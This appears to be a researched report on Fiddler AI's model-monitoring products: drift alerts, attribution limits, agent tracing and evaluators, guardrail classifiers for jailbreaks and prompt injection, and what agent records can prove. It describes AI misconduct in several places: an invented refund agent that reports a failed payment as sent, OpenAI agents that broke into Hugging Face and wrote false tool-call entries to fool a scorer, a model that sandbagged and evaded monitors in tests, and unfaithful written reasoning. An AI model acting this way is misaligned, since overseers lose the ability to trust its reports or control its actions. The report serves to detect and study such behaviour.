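Small samples can also set off alerts when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with different batch sizes and amounts of drift. PSI produced frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 records and was more stable in larger ones. Basic statistics give a similar result. With ten evenly filled bins and a large reference dataset, chance alone would push PSI above 0.1 in roughly a third of batches of 100 records, but in only about 2% of batches of 200. A company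 with little traffic can reduce the problem by checking weekly instead of daily, but it will learn of real problems later.

False alarms also accumulate across inputs. A company that checks 20 inputs every day makes 600 comparisons a month, so even a 1% error rate would produce about six false alarms. The same study tested the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. The correction greatly reduced false alarms but often caused the tests to miss real drift.

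Even accurate drift alerts don't always lead to better models. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that keep learning from a stream of data, where an alarm typically causes the model to adapt. In 12 of 29 combinations of model, detector and dataset, more correct alarms went with higher error. Two combinations showed the reverse, and the other 15 showed no significant relationship. One possible reason is that restarting a model too often discards useful data. The finding is tentative because it is a correlation and changed considerably when the researchers counted correct alarms differently. It also applies less directly to Fiddler, whose alerts go to people who can investigate before retraining a model. Still, it is a reason to test whether automatic retraining helps before relying on drift alerts to trigger it.

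### The limits of attributions

Later research has supported the main point of *The Explanation Game*. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) pointed out that the usual reference score is an average, which may not match the score of any real case. If a model gives every applicant either 0 or 1 and the average is 0.5, an explanation that starts from the average compares each applicant with a score that no applicant received. The paper noted that Merrick and Taly's approach allows comparisons with real cases but still requires someone to choose them.

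Often no substitute value is neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Fiddler includes simple methods that replace an input with zero or the mean. Its documentation notes that zero can have its own meaning, since an applicant with no income is far from typical.

Repeated explanations of the same decision can also differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies three sources of randomness: the groups of inputs that the software samples, the values it substitutes, and the model's training. Fiddler SHAP's confidence intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling the reference cases, but not for how the explanation would change if the customer chose a different reference group or retrained the model.

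SHAP's results also depend on how a developer prepares the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that changing how a model's data represents age, for instance by grouping ages into bands, can change the importance SHAP assigns to it. This is a particular concern in checks for discrimination, where a low attribution for age could reassure an auditor even though the model's decisions still depend on it. Similarly, SHAP gives no attribution to an applicant's race if the model never receives it, but the model may still use a postcode closely related to race.

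When inputs are related, substitution can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The training data includes no such person, so the model's score for one may be meaningless, yet that score still affects the explanation. Restricting the substitutes to realistic combinations avoids this but brings back the fault in the hiring example, where lifting received credit even though the rule ignored it. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still lists related inputs among the important limitations of Shapley methods.

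An attribution describes how the model calculates its score, not what causes the outcome. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the wider system that produced the data. Causal explanations of that system require extra information that standard SHAP doesn't use, such as which inputs can influence which others. In the Lending Club example, the number of recently opened accounts contributed most to the applicant's predicted risk. If the applicant had opened fewer accounts, the model might have approved the loan, but the applicant would not necessarily have been more likely to repay it.

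## How Fiddler records and scores what agents do

Fiddler can monitor a loan model by comparing columns of numbers, because the model takes one set of inputs and returns one score. An AI agent has no single prediction to compare. Each of its steps depends on earlier ones, and two runs on the same request may take different paths. Fiddler AI warned in its Series C post that any step can fail, time out or return "a subtly wrong answer that still looks plausible".

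Fiddler records an agent's steps in order, scores selected steps, and lets a developer move from a bad score to the steps around it. It does this because a score for the final answer may show that a task went wrong but not where, and an average over the steps can mislead. If an agent takes ten steps per task, gets each one right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its average step score is 98%, but it completes only about 82% of its tasks correctly.

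### From agent code to traces

A developer first adds code to the agent, called instrumentation, that reports each step as a record called a span. For a model call, the span contains the model's name and settings, the prompt, the reply and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually charge). For a tool call, it contains the tool's name, the arguments and the result. Both kinds of span include timing and any error message, according to Fiddler's *Agentic Observability*.

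The spans follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for describing what software does and sending that data to monitoring systems. Each span includes the ID of its trace and of the span that started it, so Fiddler can arrange the spans as a tree. In Fiddler's *Google ADK Quick Start*, a weather agent produces one span for its run, one for the call to Google's Gemini model and one for the weather tool. A session ID links the traces from one conversation. If a customer asks for a refund and later asks when it will arrive, Fiddler records two traces in the same session.

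The agent's program holds finished spans in memory and sends them in batches. Fiddler estimates that this adds less than 5% overhead and that traces appear on its dashboard within one or two minutes. If the operating system kills the program abruptly, the unsent spans are lost, according to Fiddler's *LangGraph SDK*. A developer could lose the last steps before a crash, which are often the most useful.

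OpenTelemetry doesn't remove every difference between toolkits, because many use their own names for the same field. In release 26.16, Fiddler turned on a table of more than 140 field-name translations for all customers. Mistakes in translation can distort scores. Until release 26.27, Fiddler filed the tool arguments from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, under the field for user prompts, so an evaluator meant for prompts could score the contents of a file as if a user had typed them.

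Fiddler's documentation broadly supports Otto's report that the software works with LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google ADK. For LangGraph and ADK, Fiddler supplies packages that create the spans automatically after a few lines of setup. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models and agents, Fiddler has a package that works with agents built with Strands, Amazon's agent toolkit, but not with every Bedrock agent. For other toolkits, developers can create model and tool spans by hand, as Fiddler's *OpenTelemetry Quick Start* describes, but the trace then contains only the steps they remembered to include.

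### How evaluators score a span

Rules determine which spans an evaluator scores. According to Fiddler's *Evaluator Rules*, the software checks whether a new span's name or type matches the rule. If it does, the software copies chosen fields from the span into the evaluator's inputs, runs the evaluator and stores the score. A rule for model calls might copy the retrieved documents into an input called "context" and the model's reply into one called "response".

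Fiddler supplies about ten evaluators. Its faithfulness evaluators check whether the context supports the reply. Others check whether the reply addresses the question, whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, or whether a span contains personal data. Customers can also write a Custom Judge, which is a prompt that has a language model choose from a fixed set of results, such as "supported" and "unsupported".

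Fiddler's documented rules take their inputs from one span at a time. *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the rival monitoring company Datadog, describes judges that can receive one span, a whole trace or every trace in a session. A Fiddler evaluator can still use the results of earlier steps if they appear in the span it scores. They often do, because an agent's program normally adds each tool result to the model's next input, but the customer has to choose the field that contains those results.

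To change a rule's filters or inputs, or to choose a different evaluator for it, customers have to create a new rule. Deleting the old rule also deletes its scores and any alerts that depend on it, but if customers keep it, it counts toward the default limit of 100 rules per application. Customers can edit the evaluator itself or switch it to another language model without creating a new rule, so older and newer scores under the same rule may not be comparable.

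### An invented example: the refund that never went out

Recall the agent that promised a customer a refund after its payment call had failed. For an $80 order, its trace might contain these spans:

| Span | Step | What the span records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent run, parent of the other spans | The customer's request and the final reply | OK |
| 2 | Model call | A request to look up the order | OK |
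| 3 | Order lookup tool | $80, delivered 12 days ago | OK |
| 4 | Model call | A request to refund $80 | OK |
| 5 | Payment tool | "Payment service unavailable" | Error |
| 6 | Model call | "Your $80 refund has been sent." | OK |

A faithfulness evaluator on span 6 should give the false report a low score if its context includes the payment error, because the reply contradicts that error. A Custom Judge could check more specifically whether the reply claims that an action succeeded when the tool results show that it failed. It would also need the payment error in its context.

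The answer relevance evaluator would probably miss the problem, because the reply directly answers the customer's request. Coherence, conciseness and sentiment evaluators would miss it too, since the message is clear, short and polite. A search for personal data or unsafe prompts would find nothing wrong.

Fiddler's error-rate chart would count the failed payment in span 5, but it would do the same if the agent had told the customer the truth. It could also miss the failure, because it uses the status recorded on each span, and some tools return an error message as ordinary text without recording an error.

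An evaluator given the wrong context can still flag a false reply by coincidence. With Fiddler's LangGraph package, context that a developer attaches after a retrieval step stays attached to later model calls until the developer clears it. If the order record were still the context for span 6, a faithfulness evaluator might flag the reply because the record doesn't mention a refund. But it would also flag a truthful reply after a successful payment.

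An agent that pays a refund under last year's policy would be harder to catch. Its reply should get a high faithfulness score because it agrees with the retrieved document, and the document should count as relevant because it is about refunds. A judge could find the mistake only if its inputs showed that the policy was out of date.

### Testing before release

Developers can run the same evaluators on an agent before customers use it. They prepare a dataset of tasks, each with inputs and, where possible, an expected output, then run each version of the agent on those tasks and compare the scores. Fiddler's *Agentic AI Overview* describes a Python package for this that includes more than 14 ready-made evaluators.

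A comparison between two versions of an agent is fair only if both are tested on the same tasks. Since release 26.24, Fiddler has given a dataset a new version number whenever someone changes its items, and each experiment shows the version it used. If the pass rate rises from 80% to 90% with a new version of the agent, a developer can check whether someone removed difficult cases between the two experiments.

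A difference in scores on a small test set can still be due to chance. Suppose a new version passes 93 of 100 tasks, up from 90, because it fixes five failures and introduces two. If the two versions were equally good, the seven changed results would split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time. The developer needs more tasks, or several runs of each one, before concluding that the new version is better.

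A fixed set also finds only the failures its tasks can provoke. If the payment tool works in every test, the refund agent never has to report a failed payment. Since release 26.12, developers have been able to fill such gaps by selecting spans from live use and copying their inputs, outputs and tool results into a dataset. To turn the false refund report into a test case, someone would have to replace the agent's recorded reply with a correct one, and the test would have to make the payment fail again.

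### Monitoring after release

After an agent's release, Fiddler's rules score new spans as they arrive, and dashboards show how the scores change. A fall in faithfulness suggests that the agent is giving more answers its sources don't support. According to Fiddler, other charts show changes in how often an agent uses each tool, how many steps it takes, how often it retries and how often it hands work to another agent. These measures don't require evaluating any text.

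If the refund agent starts looking up each order three times instead of once, its average number of steps will rise. The cause might be a new model, a slow database or a seasonal change in what customers ask. As with drift in a predictive model, the chart shows that something changed but not whether the change did harm.

Customers can set alerts on these measures. Before saving an alert, they can plot its threshold against past data and count how often it would have gone off. This helps them avoid a threshold that triggers an alert every day, though they can't tell from the count whether those alerts would have pointed to real problems.

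Scores can also change when the judge model changes. On 12 January 2027, Fiddler plans to switch evaluators that still use its hosted Llama 3.1 8B model to Ministral 3 8B, unless a customer has opted out. The company tells customers to check their alert thresholds afterwards. A retailer whose faithfulness scores fell that day would need to score some older traces with the new judge before concluding that its agent had got worse.

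When a chart shows a problem, a developer can select a point on it to see the underlying spans. In the refund example, the low score leads to span 6. The developer then opens the full trace, sees the payment error in span 5 and finds that the model received the error but reported success. Deutscher reported Fiddler's claim that its software makes the faulty step easier to identify. The trace puts the relevant evidence in one place, but a person still has to decide which step caused the failure. This example has two faults that need different repairs, because the payment service caused the missing refund and the last model call caused the false message.

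### How well language models find the faulty step

Language models could take over some of this diagnosis, but they did it poorly in two studies from 2025. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have let the task succeed. Language models then tried to identify both. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

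*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) looked for every error in a trace instead of one decisive mistake. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from software engineering and information-retrieval tasks. Models had to give the location and type of each error. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their figures probably understate what the best models could do in late 2026. The gap between naming the agent and naming the step is more informative. An early mistake can look harmless until a later step depends on it, and a judge may attribute the failure to the step where the damage became visible.

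Neither study tested Fiddler's evaluators, which usually have a simpler task, such as checking one reply against one payment result rather than searching a long trace for an unknown error. But the judge models Fiddler hosts are small, with about eight billion parameters, although customers can connect larger ones from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Fiddler wrote that its main built-in evaluators perform at least as well on Ministral as on Llama, but gave no accuracy figures with that claim.

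Customers can measure a judge's accuracy on their own data. Fiddler lets staff add their own scores to spans, so a retailer could have employees label a few hundred refund conversations and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample should include plenty of known failures, because if only 1% of replies were false, a judge that approved everything would agree with the employees 99% of the time.

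### Missing and sampled records

Fiddler has no trace of an agent that nobody connected to it, so an agent that an employee built with a personal account and left unconnected would not appear on its dashboards. Finding such agents requires other data, such as Falcon's records from endpoints. A company can cover many agents at once by connecting a gateway, but a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If an agent calls a payment service directly, the gateway may record the model's request for a payment but not the service's response.

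The traces a connected agent sends may also leave out important content. According to Fiddler, the built-in tracing in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, omits the model's replies and includes tool inputs and outputs only if someone turns on a setting. A separate Fiddler plugin captures the replies. Gemini CLI cuts long tool requests at 10,000 characters, so a trace may show only the beginning of a file the agent wrote.

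Busy applications often sample their traces to save money. Fiddler suggests that high-volume applications send it only 5–10% of their traces, or 1–5% if cost is the main concern. At 5%, if a customer disputes a refund, there is a one-in-twenty chance that Fiddler has the trace. Sampling before traces are sent therefore works for estimating averages but not for investigating particular cases.

Companies can instead keep every trace and score only some. Fiddler's *Configure Evaluator Downsampling* describes this option, which was still in private preview. The software samples whole traces, so it scores all of a trace's matching spans or none. Rules with the same sampling rate select the same traces, so a second evaluator at that rate skips the same traces as the first.

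Fiddler recommends scoring at least 1,000 traces in each monitoring period, which is enough to track a common problem but not a rare one. If an agent handled 100,000 tasks a day and gave 20 false refund reports, a 10% sample would contain about two of them on average, and none on roughly one day in eight. Fiddler advises customers to score every trace when they need exhaustive checks, such as for compliance.

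### Storage and private data

Traces take up more space than the conversations they record, because each model call can include the whole history up to that point. If every step adds 1,000 words, the first call contains 1,000 words and the tenth contains 10,000, so a trace of ten calls stores 55,000 words for a 10,000-word history. Microsoft's agent software also duplicates text, according to the company's guidance, because the spans for the agent and for its chat client both contain the prompts and responses.

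Customers can limit storage by deleting old traces automatically. Fiddler introduced retention limits for new deployments in release 26.9 and later began a private preview that lets administrators choose a period as short as seven days. A short period saves money, but someone owed a refund may not notice it is missing until their next card statement, after the trace has been deleted.

The same records can expose private data. A refund trace may contain a name, an address and part of a card number, copied into several spans. Microsoft advises developers to record prompts, responses and tool results only during development or testing, because they might reveal users' information. Following that advice would remove much of the evidence that Fiddler's evaluators need in production.

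Fiddler lets customers control what they send, encrypts the data in transit and can run in a customer's own cloud. Customers can also delete up to 1,000 traces in one request, which Fiddler intends for occasional clean-ups. Fiddler's evaluator for personal data can help find traces to delete, but it only checks spans that Fiddler has already received. Removing sensitive fields before they leave the agent is safer, as long as the developer keeps the evidence needed for evaluation. In the refund example, the evaluator needs the payment tool's error message but not the customer's address or card number.

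## How Fiddler's guardrail models screen prompts and responses

Fiddler's guardrails check prompts and responses in time to block them, whereas evaluators that score stored traces can find a bad reply only after the agent has sent it. Most of the checks use Centor, a family of small language models that Fiddler has trained for specific tasks. CrowdStrike had already sought similar screening when it agreed to buy Pangea.

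### From Trust Models to Centor

Centor is a new name for older technology. The guardrails grew out of the Trust Service, which ran on what Fiddler called Trust Models. According to Fiddler AI, the guardrails used the same models to accept or reject text in a running application.

On 19 May 2026 Fiddler renamed the Trust Models. "Fast Safety", for example, became "Centor Safety". Customers didn't have to change their code, because the names that programs use to call the models stayed the same. Fiddler updated the safety model in June, so accuracy figures from 2025 are for an earlier version.

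### What goes in and what comes out

Fiddler AI's *Guardrails* describes four checks.

| Check | Text in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A prompt or response | 11 scores from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe) |
| Faithfulness | A response and its source documents | One score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported) |
| Personal and health data | A prompt or response | The type and position of each item, with a confidence score |
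| Secrets | A prompt or response | The type and position of each password or access key |

The secrets check searches for about 42 known formats of access keys and other credentials, and for strings too random to be ordinary text. It doesn't use a language model. The other checks use Centor models.

The safety model gives separate scores for illegal, hateful, harassing, racist, sexist, violent, sexual, harmful and unethical content, and for roleplaying and jailbreaking. Jailbreaking means prompting a model in a way meant to make it break its rules. Fiddler groups prompt injection with jailbreaking instead of scoring it separately.

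A threshold turns each score into a decision. If a prompt scores 0.62 for jailbreaking, an application with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Fiddler recommends 0.5 for all 11 safety scores. Before June 2026, customers used thresholds as low as 0.1, and Fiddler warns that keeping that setting will block harmless text.

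An example in the documentation shows how much the threshold matters. When a user says they are dangerous and will wreak havoc on the world, the highest of the 11 scores is 0.119, for harmful content. The message would be flagged at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5. The example may come from the older model, so it doesn't prove that the current one would miss the threat.

The faithfulness check measures whether the sources support a response, not whether it is true. In Fiddler's example, a response calls two breeds small companion dogs. The source text describes both as small but never mentions companionship, so the response scores 0.194, below the 0.5 needed to pass. A response can also pass and still be wrong, like the refund reply based on last year's policy.

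The check for personal data covers 13 types of information by default and 28 on request. The documentation's example output lists an email address, a street address and a phone number but not the name Jane Smith, although names are a default type. Fiddler later added format checks for items such as card numbers and email addresses, which it said would reduce false matches and catch some items the model had missed.

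### From a score to a block

If an application calls the guardrails directly, it receives the scores, and its developers decide how it responds. It might refuse the request, remove the sensitive part, send it to a person for review, or allow it and log it. If the customer connects the guardrails to a gateway, the gateway can block the text. With Claude Code, the guardrails block prompts that contain secrets or personal data, but ask Claude to rewrite flagged replies.

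Customers who only want an alert can run the safety model on stored traces and get an email when a score crosses a threshold. Fiddler can show guardrail decisions made through the LiteLLM gateway if the customer has set up tracing there, but it keeps no record of decisions made through AgentGateway, Portkey or Claude Code. An application that calls the guardrails directly has to keep its own log.

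Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Since release 26.30, Fiddler has blocked unchecked prompts by default, whether the check timed out or the text was longer than 50,000 characters. Some gateway connections previously let text through after a failed check. The new default prevents this, but a fault in the guardrails can now interrupt the application, and harmless text from a long coding-agent session can be blocked for exceeding the limit. Customers can reverse the default on some gateways.

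### Why Fiddler uses small models

A language model with fewer parameters does less computation for each word, so it can run faster and on cheaper hardware. A model that only scores text for safety can be small because it doesn't need to write essays or solve equations. Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) compares the company's models with larger ones. Fiddler's faithfulness model took 120 milliseconds and cost $0.014 per million characters. Ragas, an evaluation tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, took 8.2 seconds and cost $0.04.

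That is a saving of 65%. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Centor Models* now advertises a saving of "up to 98%" over outside models, based on the company's own cost calculator. The calculator compares Centor with nine models at different prices, so the saving over the cheapest will be smaller. Fiddler also says that Centor has no charge per evaluation, but the computers that run it still cost money.

Privacy is another reason. A company that uses an outside model as a judge has to send the model's provider the text it wants checked, which may include customers' names or its own trade secrets. Centor can run in the company's own cloud or on a network with no internet connection, but a company that uses Fiddler's hosted service still sends the text to Fiddler.

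Small models handle a narrower range of inputs than large ones, so Fiddler offers an optional feature that detects inputs unlike Centor's training data and passes them to a larger general-purpose model. Fiddler says the text stays in the customer's environment. It gives no separate figure for the delay from this second check, which probably takes longer. The guardrails support only English, according to Fiddler AI's *Guardrails FAQ*.

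There is some independent evidence that a small specialised model can beat a larger general one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested detectors on the text that tools return to agents, some of which contained prompt injections. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best detector, which has about 300 million parameters, caught 82% of injections on one agent benchmark and all of them on another. Two general models with seven and eight billion parameters caught between 54% and 78%, even though they also received the user's request. Both were small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the best general models.

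### What 80 milliseconds adds up to

Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Guardrails* gives the delay as under 80 milliseconds, the same figure Deutscher attributed to the company. Few people would notice that delay in a single chatbot reply, but an agent might call its model 20 times during one task. If the application checks the text before and after every call, it runs 40 checks. At 80 milliseconds each, run in sequence, they add 3.2 seconds.

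An application can shorten the wait by sending a prompt to the model and the guardrails at the same time, then holding back the response until the prompt passes. If the model takes longer than the check, only the 20 response checks add a delay, 1.6 seconds in total. This doesn't work for secrets such as passwords, because they have already reached the model by the time the check finds them.

Fiddler's other figures are slightly higher. It promises less than 100 milliseconds in its FAQ and measured 105 to 120 milliseconds in its April 2025 test. At 120 milliseconds each, the 40 checks would take 4.8 seconds. According to the FAQ, delays grow when the application and the guardrails run on different networks, and can spike when usage surges.

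### Fiddler's accuracy figures

The most detailed accuracy figures come from Fiddler's own test in April 2025, which used the Trust Models. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Fiddler | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety | OpenAI-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Toxic language | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 (OpenAI Moderation) |
| Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 (Ragas with GPT-4o) |

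F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really bad, with recall, the share of bad texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fiddler came first on every task, but by only 0.02 on jailbreaks. It said the datasets were public and that its models hadn't trained on the examples, but it didn't name the datasets, so outsiders can't repeat the test. It also reported each product's "best" F1, which normally means choosing the threshold that gives the highest result. This probably favoured Fiddler, because its continuous scores allow many thresholds, while Amazon's and Microsoft's products offered only low, medium and high settings.

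The test sets also had equal numbers of good and bad examples. Real traffic is usually mostly harmless, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks finds 950 and misses 50. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 8.7% of its 10,940 alerts are then real attacks.

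The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. When attacks are rare, f matters far more than c. If the detector caught every attack, the share of alerts that are real attacks would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, down from 1%, that share would rise to 49%.

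Changing the threshold affects both rates. These invented figures show how the trade-off might look for the same million requests:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The right threshold depends on how the company uses alerts. If each alert blocks a request, the medium threshold turns away 9,990 legitimate requests. If alerts go to a security analyst who spends three minutes on each, the 10,940 alerts take about 550 hours. A company could block requests at a high threshold and use a lower one to keep records that it checks only when something else looks wrong.

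A good result on a balanced test can hide this problem. A detector that caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless prompts would match Fiddler's F1 of 0.94 for jailbreaks. Among the million requests, it would raise 59,940 false alarms, and only 1.5% of its alerts would be actual attacks. Fiddler's report doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so its models may do better or worse than this.

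Fiddler also reported an AUC of 0.98 for jailbreaks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, and it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one when 2% of cases were attacks. A detector with an AUC of 0.936 did better, but about three-quarters of its alerts were false.

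### Independent tests of similar models

No independent accuracy test of Centor appears to be public. Tests of similar models suggest that a false-alarm rate of 1% is achievable but far from guaranteed. Among the detectors that Liu tested, the false-alarm rate on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to more than 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the maximum injection score. It flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

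False alarms affect a larger share of tasks than of individual checks because one false alarm can stop a task with many steps. Even at a false alarm rate of 1% per check, a task with 40 independent checks has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

Liu also found that success on one benchmark did not reliably predict success on another. At a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Fiddler said its models hadn't trained on the test examples, but they could still have trained on very similar text.

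Security teams may see more false alarms than other users because their ordinary work involves writing about attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors. One had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure isn't an estimate of everyday performance.

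General safety models face the same trade-off. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and identified PolyGuard-8B as one of the more balanced, with 9.58% of unsafe prompts missed and 9.11% of safe ones wrongly flagged. Determined attackers can get past these classifiers, so detection rates on fixed test sets are best treated as upper limits.

A customer can estimate Centor's false-alarm rate by running it on live traffic for a week without blocking anything. If attacks are rare, nearly all the flagged requests will be harmless, so the share of requests flagged will be close to the false-alarm rate. In the example of a million requests, 1.09% would be flagged, compared with a true false-alarm rate of 1%. Measuring how many attacks the models miss is harder, because the customer needs known attacks that resemble the ones its agents will face.

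## What an agent's record can and cannot prove

Guardrails are meant to stop harmful text before anyone acts on it. CrowdStrike mainly promises that Fiddler will help a company establish afterwards what every agent did, why it acted, and whether it stayed within its task. Alspach reported that Kurtz told the Barcelona audience a company couldn't answer a regulator's questions about an agent by saying "The model did it". Kurtz said Fiddler's technology would let the company explain what the agent did "and more importantly, why".

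### What the agent did

An agent's own account is the weakest evidence of its actions. In the earlier example, the agent told a customer it had sent an $80 refund when the payment had failed. The trace is better evidence because it contains the payment tool's reply, which the model didn't write. But the code that reports each step usually runs in the same program as the agent, so the trace isn't fully independent. The best evidence comes from a system the agent can't alter.

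| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | What the agent told the customer | The refund may not exist |
| The model's request to the payment tool | What the agent tried to do | The tool may have rejected the request |
| The tool's reply in the trace | What the tool reported at the time | The payment may have failed later |
| The payment company's ledger | Whether the money moved | The payment may have broken the refund policy |

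Outside evidence of what a coding agent did can come from the computer it works on. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian can reconstruct the full chain of an agent's actions when it detects an attack or malicious behaviour. If the agent reports that it ran tests, but Falcon's sensor recorded no test program starting on that computer, the report is probably false.

Outside records matter because some agents have falsified their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 7% contained tool calls that didn't match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot,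 but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

A common protection for logs would not have exposed these false entries. Software can store a code with each entry, calculated from that entry and all the earlier ones, so that editing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. The codes reveal edits, but the agents' entries were already false when the system recorded them. A refund agent with three tools has little opportunity to create such entries, but a coding agent has more if it can run commands on the computer that produces its trace.

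Even an accurate trace covers only agents that someone has connected, so CrowdStrike's promise to show what "every agent" did also depends on finding the unconnected ones.

### Which step failed and why the model took it

In the refund example, the trace shows that the model received the payment error and still reported success, but not why. The model may have overlooked the error or assumed that the payment service would try again.

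A developer can test possible causes by repeating the step with one thing changed. Suppose the model falsely reports success in 9 of 20 runs when the error reads "Payment service unavailable". The developer changes the error to "Payment failed. No money was sent", and the model correctly reports the failure in all 20 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 800 such experiments. The test identifies a cause and a fix, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

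Fiddler's explanations of predictive models use the same idea. The test works only if the developer has the model's full original input and can still run the same version. It also checks only the causes the developer thinks of.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, looks like a direct explanation of why the model acted. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what caused the answer.

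Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026).

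That paper also describes a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Both models in Anthropic's hint study are now old, and hints may be an unusually hard test of faithfulness, because a model given the answer doesn't need to reason its way to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

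*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning to test whether their answers depend on it. If an error carries through to the answer, the model was using the text, whereas a model that still answers correctly probably got there another way. The study found that the difficulty of the task affected how much the written reasoning mattered. An agent's reasoning may therefore be better evidence about a complicated plan than about a one-line reply to a customer.

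Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. Some models answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X, and write a justification each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed parts of prompts and found a wider range of cases, including some in which the reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision. These findings don't show how common the problem is.

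The newest models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning; the score for this rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests undetected and sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

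OpenAI cautioned that its evidence came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and said the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning may be most faithful when a model needs it, and a more capable model may need it for fewer tasks.

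### How much reasoning outside tools receive

Fiddler's customers usually see less of a model's reasoning than these researchers did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally given outside developers summaries and kept the raw text private, partly to stop rivals from training models on it, so a trace may contain only a summary of reasoning that was itself incomplete. But a company that runs an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, on its own computers can record the full text.

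During METR's investigation, OpenAI let METR's team read the raw reasoning in full but let them quote only thirty passages in the published report, so they paraphrased others.

### What METR could infer about motive

METR had far better evidence than most companies would have about their agents. It had the transcripts, the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. It concluded that the break-in "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test was scored, rather than a wish to steal the answers.

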